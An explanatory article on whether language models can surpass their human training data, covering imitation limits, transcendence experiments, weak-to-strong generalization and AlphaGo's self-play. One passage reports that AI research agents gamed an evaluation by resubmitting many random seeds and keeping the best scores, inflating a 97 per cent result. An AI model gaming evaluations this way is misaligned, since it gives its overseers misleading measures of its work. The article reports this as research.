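# Imitation, then self-improvement: can AI models exceed the human data they learn from?

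## The two-stage picture of training

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train these models in several steps, which are commonly grouped into two stages. In the imitation stage, the model learns to reproduce what people wrote. In the self-improvement stage, it produces its own answers, the answers are scored, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones.

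The description borrows from the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to copy human moves, then played against itself, and went on to beat the best human players. People disagree about whether language models can take the same route. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, raised the question for a wide audience in two recorded talks, *Intro to Large Language Models* (November 2023) and *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (early 2025).

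### From web pages to an assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses a great deal of text from the internet. FineWeb is a public dataset that the company Hugging Face filtered from web crawls, and Karpathy considers it fairly representative of what the large developers use internally. It takes up about 44 terabytes and contains about 15 trillion tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A token can be a short word or a piece of a longer one, and GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens. Karpathy's slides *State of GPT* (2023) equate a token to roughly three quarters of a word, so FineWeb contains about 11 trillion words.

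The training program goes through this text in short windows. In an example from the 2025 talk, a window ends in the words "viewing single" and the next token in the source is "post". The untrained network gives "post" a probability of 3 per cent and "direction" 4 per cent. The program then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the network next gives "post" 4 per cent and "direction" 2. After trillions of such adjustments, the predictions are good. In Karpathy's example from the 2023 talk, a trained network might give "mat" a probability of 97 per cent after the words "cat sat on a".

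The procedure minimises the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole text. If 70 per cent of writers continue a phrase one way and 30 per cent another, the model scores best by assigning those continuations probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent. The model is therefore trained to match how often people write each continuation, including the mistaken ones.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Karpathy shows one generating what looks like an online shop's page for a book, with a title, an author and an ISBN of about the right length. The model made all of it up, and the ISBN probably doesn't belong to any real book.

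A base model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the simplest way to choose one is to draw at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, T = 0.5 changes them to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and T = 0.25 raises the first to 94 per cent. When T is near zero, the model nearly always gives its most probable output. A model with the same parameters can therefore behave like a random member of the crowd that wrote the data or like the crowd's most common opinion, and the two can differ a good deal in quality.

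Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training procedure as pretraining but different data. The developer hires people to write both questions and ideal answers, following written instructions. In Karpathy's example, the question asks for a short introduction to the relevance of the term "monopsony" in economics, and a person writes the ideal reply. Such a dataset might contain 100,000 conversations, which is tiny compared with the pretraining text but much more carefully made. After this training, the model behaves like an assistant, but it does so by imitating the people hired to write the answers.

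In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. It samples many answers to the same question, a scorer gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely. For example, if the model samples eight solutions to an arithmetic problem whose answer is 3, and five of them end in 3, those five get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The update then shifts probability towards the steps in the five successful solutions. In symbols, fine-tuning raises log p(y | x) for an answer y that a person wrote to question x. Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward, which is the sum of p(y | x) · r(x, y) over all the answers y that the model could give. Computing this doesn't require a human-written answer, though the reward r may still depend on human judgement.

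How much human judgment the second stage needs depends on how answers are scored. For the arithmetic problem, a program called a checker compares the final number with a known answer, without human judgment. No such program exists for jokes. Karpathy calculates that having people score them would take a billion judgments for 1,000 updates, each on 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sampled jokes per prompt. Developers therefore train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how people would rank the jokes, and use its predictions as scores. In Karpathy's illustration, people rank five jokes for each of 1,000 prompts, or 5,000 jokes in all. This method of training with a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The *State of GPT* slides list training the reward model as a separate step between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

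### Where Karpathy puts the ceiling

Karpathy states the two-stage picture most plainly in his 2025 talk. He shows a DeepMind plot that compares two Go networks, one trained to imitate expert players and one trained by reinforcement learning, with Lee Sedol, among the strongest human players of his time. The imitation network improves, then levels off below Lee, while the reinforcement learning network surpasses him. Karpathy draws a general conclusion from this: "You can't fundamentally go beyond a human player if you're just imitating human players."

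The second kind of training should escape the limits of human data because it has a different target. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver et al. (2016) say that reinforcement learning adjusts the network towards the correct goal of winning games, rather than predicting human moves as accurately as possible. That goal doesn't require the program to play like a human. The famous example is move 37 of a game against Lee, which looked brilliant in hindsight. Karpathy cites an estimate that a human would have had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. He expects something comparable from language models in principle, perhaps analogies no person would draw or reasoning in a notation that is no longer English, but says this would require a very large and varied set of practice problems.

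The plot supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), the early versions of AlphaGo learned from 100,000 games by top amateurs. If the network in the plot learned from similar games, it fell short of a professional champion who was not among the people it copied, as almost any theory of imitation would predict. The plot doesn't show whether such a network can surpass the amateurs themselves.

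Karpathy's earlier talk, from 2023, is more about the obstacle to self-improvement than its promise. He argued that self-play worked for AlphaGo because a finished game has a winner, which provides a reward that is automatic, reliable and easy to compute. Language in general has no equivalent. He thought self-improvement was possible in narrow domains that do have such a reward, and left the general case open. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had raised the same objection in 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without any human games. He told Scientific American that the approach would fail on ill-structured problems like understanding language, which have no clear objective function.

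A reward model only partly fills the gap. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM capabilities* reports Karpathy's thought experiment of training AlphaGo this way. People would compare pairs of board positions, about 100,000 times, and say which they prefer. A network would learn to predict their preferences, and the program would then optimise for positions that the network scores highly, even though such positions can still lose the game. Karpathy dismisses this as a "vibe check".

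By early 2025 the narrow domains had proved wide enough to matter, since they included mathematics and programming, which both have checkers. In a later post, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Karpathy gives these checkers as one reason why paid coding models had improved so much while a free voice assistant still answered simple questions badly. Etzioni's objection still holds for essays, advice and jokes, but no longer for language as a whole, because proofs and programs are also text.

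### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton written as a chapter for an MIT Press book, uses this picture to argue where the whole field must go. Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They believe that the knowledge developers can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is rapidly approaching a limit.

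The essay gives two reasons. The first is that most of the sources good enough to improve an already strong model have been used up, or soon will be. The second is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people understand, so no existing text contains them. A fresh supply of good text would solve only the first problem. The essay also says that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing", but it gives no measurement to support this. Its claim about the ceiling is more cautious than Karpathy's. It says that imitation on its own "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence "across many important topics and tasks", which leaves room for exceptions.

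They argue that human data should be replaced by experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting in an environment and observing what happens. Such data gets harder and richer as the system gets stronger, while any fixed method of making synthetic data soon falls behind. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language. It began with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. Its reinforcement learning algorithm then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, and AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school pupils. The proving system accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it could check the generated proofs automatically.

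Silver and Sutton want to extend this beyond mathematics. Their future systems would learn over months or years instead of single conversations, would act through computers and laboratory equipment, and might reason in forms other than human language. Rewards would come from measured consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate, a pupil's exam results or the strength of a new material. If rewards depended on a human rater judging actions in advance, the system could not find strategies that the rater underestimates. To support their case, Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained on human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one of 1,000 years ago by God, and one of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics, and that people needed experiments to move from each way of thinking to a better one.

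This is a persuasive argument against relying on imitation alone, but it doesn't show that human data should be dropped. The physicists who went beyond Newton had first learned from him, and AlphaProof started from human proofs. Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites. They also explain why the field moved away from learning by experience. Programs that taught themselves games had a simulator and one precise reward, and they never progressed to open-ended problems, while models trained on human text could do many kinds of tasks to some degree. Silver's new laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, now plans a system with no pretraining and no imitation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. That announcement comes from an investor and reports no results.

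### Three claims in one picture

Karpathy, Silver and Sutton all present the picture as a single story. It contains three claims:

- A model that only imitates people cannot do better than the people it imitates.
- Training on its own scored outputs makes a model better.
- Such training can take a model past what human data contains.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose a model solves one kind of school problem 60 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning raises this to 95 per cent. Self-generated signals have clearly helped, but the model has not gone beyond human data, because teachers could already solve every one of those problems. Or suppose imitation has no firm limit, because a model can pool the knowledge of many writers who each knew only part of it. Reinforcement learning might then still be the best way to improve further, even though it would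 no longer be the only one.

People often treat evidence that models can improve themselves as evidence that they can exceed human data. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Planning in LLMs insights from AlphaGo* proposes a useful test for any system that is supposed to improve itself, which is to ask "where does improvement come from?" Computation may be drawing out something the model already knew implicitly, or new information may be coming from outside. In Go, that information comes from the rules, which determine who won every game, including games unlike any that people have played. A proof checker plays the same role in mathematics. A model that grades its own essays has no such outside source of information, so the source of any gain is much less obvious.

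The word "self" causes some confusion here. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an iterative process that runs without continuing human annotation, with the results of each round feeding the next. Outside components such as checkers, reward models and even teacher models are allowed as long as the loop is automatic. On this definition, a program that learns from a proof checker improves itself, even though people built the tool that decides whether its proofs are correct. A single round of training on scored answers would not qualify because it is not iterative, but it would be enough to show that self-generated signals help.

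### What "exceeding human data" can mean

The claims about the ceiling and about going past human data both need a standard of comparison, and people use at least four.

The mildest way to exceed humans is to be more reliable than a typical one. Suppose people read a set of X-rays with 90 per cent accuracy and a model manages 91. *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, a letter on the site of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, uses figures like these to discuss whether a hospital should switch to the model. The higher score isn't enough to justify switching, since administrators also care about safety, bias and rare conditions, where the model may do worse. The score can also be misleading. A companion letter, *Data-Centric AI Development*, gives an example in which people who transcribe speech write the same hesitation as "um" 70 per cent of the time and "erm" 30 per cent. Two randomly chosen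 transcribers then agree in only 58 per cent of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always writes "um" agrees with a random transcriber in 70 per cent. The model scores twelve points higher than the humans, but its transcripts are no better. An imitator can get this result just by running at a low temperature.

A harder standard is to be better than every demonstrator, meaning every person or program whose output is in the training data. AlphaGo, which started from amateurs' games, met this standard when it beat Lee Sedol. Researchers call it transcendence when a model does this by imitation alone. The X-ray model could beat the average radiologist but would fail this standard if the best one reads 95 per cent of the images correctly. A model can meet the standard without being original. For example, a Go player who always chose the move that strong humans most often choose, and who never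 had a bad day, might beat each of the people it learned from.

Another standard is surprise, meaning that the model produces what its demonstrators would almost never produce. Move 37 is the usual example. Rarity alone is easy to achieve, however. AlphaGo Zero began by placing stones at random, as Quanta Magazine notes, so it played moves that no expert would consider, and it played terribly. An imitator can also produce rare moves. A model that matched human probabilities exactly and had 10,000 tries at the position would have about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of playing a 1-in-10,000 move at least once. But it could not tell that this try was the good one. A scorer has to pick it out, so the quality of the scorer matters at least as much as the inventiveness of the model.

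The most demanding standard is a verified result that no human had, such as a proof, accepted by a proof checker, of a statement that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The failed attempts matter because even a simple program that multiplies two random fifty-digit numbers produces a correct, checkable result that no person had before. AlphaProof meets two other standards but not this one. Its medal puts it well above a typical human at Olympiad problems, and Silver and Sutton add that it proves theorems very differently from human mathematicians, so it also does what its demonstrators would rarely do. But the people who set an Olympiad know the solutions before the contest begins, so a medal there brings no result that was new to mathematics. A model could also meet the most demanding standard without doing anything unusual, by settling an open question with a long, ordinary argument,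 each line of which any competent mathematician might have written given the time.

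## Whether imitation alone can exceed the people imitated

Imitation training pushes a model to match how often people give each answer, which is a reason to think the model can't outperform them. If a perfect imitator learned equally from ten chess players, sampling a move from it would be like picking one of the ten at random and asking for that player's move.

A model that copies its demonstrators at random performs at their average level. Suppose one player finds the best move 50 per cent of the time and another finds it 70 per cent of the time. A model that copies each of them half the time finds it 60 per cent of the time. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, so the imitator can't beat its best demonstrator, and it will do worse unless all the demonstrators are equally good.

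*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) turned this argument into a theorem. Let f₁ to fₖ be the demonstrators, with fᵢ(y | x) the probability that demonstrator i gives answer y to input x. A reward function r(x, y) measures how good each answer is, and R(f) is the average reward of f's answers over a set of test inputs. The model f̂ produced by imitation training transcends the demonstrators if it has a higher average reward than the best of them, R(f̂) > maxᵢ R(fᵢ). Proposition 1 rules this out because training drives f̂ to the average of the demonstrators, (f₁ + … + fₖ)/k. R(f̂) is then the average of R(f₁) to R(fₖ), which is at most the largest of them.

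The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. It also assumes that all the demonstrators face the same inputs, that a randomly chosen one answers each input, and that the model's answers are sampled from its unaltered distribution, at a temperature of 1. Few of these assumptions hold for real models, and each one that fails could allow a model to outperform its demonstrators.

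### Lowering the temperature

The assumption about temperature is the easiest to drop, because anyone who runs the model can change the temperature. Suppose every player finds the best move in a position 60 per cent of the time and makes various mistakes the other 40 per cent. At a temperature of 1, an imitator also finds the best move 60 per cent of the time. Near zero, it almost always plays the most common move, which is the best one, so it plays the position better than anyone in the data.

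Lowering the temperature can also make the imitator worse. If 60 per cent of the players make the same mistake and the other 40 per cent find the best move, the imitator finds the best move 40 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but almost never at one near zero.

Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the demonstrators, though the right answer needs only more votes than any single wrong answer. One of their results concerns specialists who each know one part of a subject and guess at random elsewhere. For example, if ten specialists are each expert on a different tenth of the questions, and every question has ten possible answers, each specialist scores 19 per cent, with 10 from knowledge and 9 from lucky guesses. An imitator of all ten gives the correct answer a probability of 19 per cent and each wrong answer 9 per cent. At a temperature of 1 it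 also scores 19 per cent, but near zero it scores 100 per cent.

They also prove that one demonstrator can be enough. If an expert usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks at random, a low-temperature copy leaves out the random picks and does better than the expert. All these results depend on the mistakes being scattered, so people who are often wrong in different ways produce better training data for this purpose than people who are wrong less often but make the same mistakes.

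### The chess experiment

Karpathy's Go plot compared an imitation network with a champion who was probably not in its data. Zhang and colleagues tested the question more directly by comparing imitation models with the strongest players those models had copied. They started with about one billion chess games played on the website Lichess from January to October 2023, and kept only games by players below a rating cap, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500 depending on the model. On rating scales of this kind, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 per cent against them.

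Each model was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 50 million parameters. It learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. It received no rules, ratings or picture of the board, so it had to learn even how to make legal moves from the text. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, which the researchers had rated at about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model that failed five times in a row to produce a legal move lost the game.

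At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers had Stockfish evaluate the positions in 100 games by the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8 to about 40 per cent. The change made little difference in most positions, but in a few it raised the chance by more than five percentage points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 per cent. The model still played far from perfect chess, but it made fewer of the blunders that lose games.

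Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its data was less varied. A player rated 1000 may be much like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, which a vote can remove, but they suggest the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. To check, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred often in the data. Moves varied most in the games capped at 1000, less at 1300 and least at 1500.

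This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique and there is no spread to measure. Another possible explanation is that a network this small, playing from text alone, levels off near 1500 whatever games it learns from, since two models with different caps ended up at about the same rating. Training a larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish the two explanations.

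Most positions are unique, so the model can't take a vote simply by counting players' choices. After about move 15, few if any players in the data have faced the position on the board. The model has to treat similar positions alike and, in effect, take the vote across them. Zhang and colleagues found that the network's internal representations grouped positions partly by which side was winning, which suggests that it does something like this.

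The experiment meets the standard of beating every demonstrator, but a model that wins this way favours the most common moves, so it is less likely than the people it copied to play a surprising move like AlphaGo's move 37. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Specialists, and questions nobody could answer

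A vote fails when most people share a misconception, even if a few know better. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this that works even at a temperature of 1. It drops the assumption that every demonstrator is equally likely to have answered every question, since on the internet lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each get 90 per cent of questions right in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's. Each would score 60 per cent on a test split evenly between the two fields. If each wrote half of the text on each subject, an imitator would also score 60 per cent. If each wrote 90 per cent of the text on their own subject, the imitator would usually answer like the right specialist and score 84 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3).

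Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection and give a necessary condition for it with two experts, a and b. Let g(a | x) be the probability that a text about x comes from a, and r(a, x) be a's average reward on x. The model can beat both experts only if the average of (r(a, x) − r(b, x)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x)) over the test questions is positive. This means the expert who writes more about a question must tend to answer it better. That seems a reasonable assumption for cryptography, but a much less safe one for subjects like nutrition, which many people write about with confidence.

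The researchers tested their ideas on invented facts, so that nothing the models had read in pretraining could help. The facts formed a network with the same structure as real ones from Wikidata, a public database, but with fictional names. Simulated experts, each with some correct facts and some false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this network. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on those paragraphs.

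With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. In the test of skill selection, each expert knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. The model came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

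In both tests, some expert already knew each answer. Abreu and colleagues use the term "skill generalisation" for cases where no expert does. For example, one person may know who wrote a novel and another may know where that author was born, but neither can say where the novel's author was born. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on single facts from many experts and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. They then tested it on questions whose two steps came from different experts.

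The model answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly, against 20 per cent for a baseline that guesses from simple statistical associations. Rewording the single facts in many ways raised the model's score to 37 per cent. Writing out the intermediate step, such as the author's name, splits a question that nobody could answer into two that somebody could. Having the model do this raised its score to over 60 per cent.

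No demonstrator could have given these answers, so the result goes beyond pooling what individuals know. It is still modest, because the model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but failed to combine them about two thirds of the time when it didn't write out the intermediate step. The questions were also short and all had the same structure. Abreu and colleagues' taxonomy doesn't cover what they call skill discovery, which would be the case most relevant to scientific research.

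A model can also exceed the best attempt in its training data if it learns from scored attempts at a task and the user then requests a high score. Zhang and colleagues point to Decision Transformer, which works this way. The method still trains by prediction, but it is no longer imitation alone, because someone or something has to supply the scores.

### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

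The theorem compares a model with its demonstrators. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher best known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, gives reasons not to equate a demonstrator with a person. His simplest example is a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The page's author picked the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. For large primes, no known method can do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

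In the theorem's terms, this page is a demonstrator that factors large numbers perfectly, even though its author may be unable to factor them. At a temperature of 1, the model still can't outperform its demonstrator on average, but this demonstrator's performance is far above human ability. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT model to match it at factoring.

Yudkowsky's other examples are less artificial. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental results that perhaps no scientist could have predicted. The same goes for much of the news. People also spend hours revising text that a model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Even human mistakes are hard to predict, since the model has to work out which mistake a particular writer will make. He compares this to an actress who plays a character's errors convincingly without being prone to them herself.

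Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being an actual human, and several readers objected to this step. Being human isn't a task with a fixed level of difficulty, and people could also do better at most of the things they attempt. One reviewer writes that he retreats in the comments to the weaker claim that human ability isn't enough to do the prediction task perfectly. The weaker claim is correct, and it is enough to answer people who think that human-written data must stop a model at human level, because training continues to reward better predictions beyond that level. Yudkowsky doesn't try to settle how far a particular network will get.

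A model may also have an ability that it doesn't use. Given the opening moves of a beginner's chess game, a perfect predictor would continue like a beginner, because the rest of the game was probably played that way. Better prediction makes a model capable of more, but getting it to play its best may take a different prompt, a lower temperature or further training.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured how well people do the prediction task itself. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, 60 people read passages of web text one token at a time and guessed what came next. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time on average. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, was right 56 per cent of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people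 who made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

Some of the gap comes from the format, since people aren't used to seeing words cut into tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. They also showed people the true next token beside one a model had produced, to test whether they could judge how probable different continuations were. People did worse than small models here too, probably in part because people are bad at stating exact probabilities and some participants found the scoring system confusing.

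Models therefore passed people years ago at next-token prediction, the task they train on, when they were still clearly worse at writing. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Prediction also rewards a huge memory for names and facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises this as a possible confounder and adds that a good predictor may still be a poor planner. The tests show that a network trained on human text can exceed human performance, but they are much weaker evidence about skills like proving theorems, where an extra point of accuracy on web text may help very little.

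### Learning from a weaker teacher

The ceiling theorem also assumes that the model learns only from the demonstrations and has an unlimited number of them. In fine-tuning, however, the model has already learned a great deal in pretraining and sees only a limited number of examples. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested what happens when the examples come from a teacher that is worse than the student could be. They wanted to know whether people will be able to supervise models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of human supervisors.

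The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labelled new examples, getting some wrong, and a much larger pretrained model, the student, learned from those labels. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, and the score from that run is the ceiling. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher). If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only copied its teacher's answers would also score 60 and recover none of it.

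The students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40 per cent when the teacher was only a little smaller and almost nothing when it was much smaller. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the job of a reward model, where they usually recovered about 10 per cent.

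Burns and colleagues explain the gains by what the student already knows. A model that has read a large part of the internet already has some grasp of whether a review is positive, and training on the weak labels mainly gets it to use that ability. The teacher's mistakes are harder to learn because they follow from the weaknesses of a small model. Larger students agreed with the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though the training pushed them all to copy the labels. The theorem implies that with unlimited labels the student would learn the mistakes too and recover nothing. The researchers saw early signs of this in some students, which improved at first and then got worse before they had gone through the data once.

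Two changes to training helped on some tasks. One rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where the teacher disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The other change uses a chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one. This helped on chess puzzles but hardly at all elsewhere.

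Burns and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these experiments that matters for the question of a human ceiling: the student models had all been pretrained on text by people who do these tasks well. The students exceeded the small model that labelled their data, but there is no sign that they exceeded the people who wrote that text. A model whose teachers are the best humans available would have no better examples to learn from, and its useful knowledge might be harder to bring out.

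Theoretical work has since tried to identify when a student should beat its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three common explanations: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or it stops training before it learns the teacher's errors. The paper also cites experiments on language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise warns against training too long on weak labels. Its bounds require a reasonably accurate teacher whose confidence matches how often it is right.

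The gain can be large under the right conditions. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analysed simple two-layer networks and found cases where the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.1 would then produce a student with an error of 0.01, up to a constant factor. In other cases they found a smaller improvement or none. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one, because a student filters out some kinds of error and inherits others. Similarly, scattered mistakes did little damage in the chess experiment, though shared ones would have done a lot.

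Results on practical tasks remain uneven. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested students on text that differed from their training data. Plain fine-tuning recovered 11 per cent of the gap for one pair of models and 30 per cent for another, while a method called RAVEN, which draws on three weak teachers, recovered 75 and 86 per cent. The gap was only about four percentage points of accuracy in each case, so 11 per cent of it is less than half a point. On tasks that require a model to act over many steps, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) reports a figure of at most 39.4 per cent. *Trust Functions* (2026) identifies confidently wrong labels as a particular danger when the data changes, and proposes learning when to trust the teacher.

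*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that when a student is already good at a task, directly imitating a weaker teacher pulls it down towards the teacher's level and damages its general ability. The paper's alternative is to train the student on the difference between two weak models, one better at the task than the other. The student learns in which direction to improve without copying either model.

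The highest figure so far comes from research that AI agents did largely by themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two Anthropic researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered at most 23 per cent of the gap. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours and recovered 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000.

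That number may be inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the ones that scored best. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were poor. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers attribute this to the base model's preferences between replies, which were too weak in that data to correct the teacher's labels.

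## Go and chess: self-play with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. DeepMind built several Go programs between 2015 and 2017. Most learned from human games, but one didn't, and DeepMind measured what imitation and self-play each contributed.

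### AlphaGo's two stages

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe AlphaGo, the first of these programs, in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They began by training a network to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, a site where people play online. On new positions, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system.

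The researchers then copied this network and improved the copy by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions, so that it didn't just learn to beat its latest version. Each game ended in a win (z = 1) or a loss (z = −1). For every move a the network made in a position s, training changed its parameters ρ in proportion to z · ∂log p(a | s)/∂ρ. This makes every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely. A blunder in a won game also becomes more likely, but over many games blunders occur more often in losses.

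AlphaGo's improved network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the imitation network. It had started as a copy of that network, so the gain came from self-play. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which simulated 100,000 continuations per move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi.

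Self-play also supplied data for a second kind of network, which predicts the winner from a position. Training it on complete human games failed because successive positions differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised results. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Replacing the human games with 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, brought the error to about 0.23 on both training positions and new ones.

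In real games, AlphaGo combined these networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. One network proposes moves to explore, and the other helps evaluate the resulting positions. The stronger self-play network was worse at proposing moves than the imitation network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. For example, if three moves deserve attention, a network that gives them probabilities of 40, 30 and 20 per cent directs the search to all three. A network that gives the first move 98 per cent leaves the others almost unexplored, even if one of them is better.

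The finished program therefore used imitation to propose moves and self-play to help judge positions. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil in October 2015. A larger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016.

### How AlphaGo Zero improves

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. For each position, the program's single network outputs a probability p for every move and a value v, which estimates who will win. Its parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

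Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high P and shifts towards those with a high Q. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in Q for every move that led there.

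Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 10 per cent. The simulations show that A leads to trouble a few moves later and B does not. By the end, the search might have tried B 1,300 times, A 200 times and all other moves 100 times. Early in a game, the program picks its move at random in proportion to these counts, so it would play B 81 per cent of the time. Later in the game, it plays the move with the highest count.

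At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. For every position the program has stored the search's probabilities π and the final result z, and it trains the network to minimise

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term moves the value towards the actual result. The second moves the network's move probabilities towards the search's, so next time the network gives B a higher probability before any search. The last term keeps the parameters θ small, which helps prevent memorisation. The improved network then guides a new search, which can go beyond what the previous search found, and the cycle repeats.

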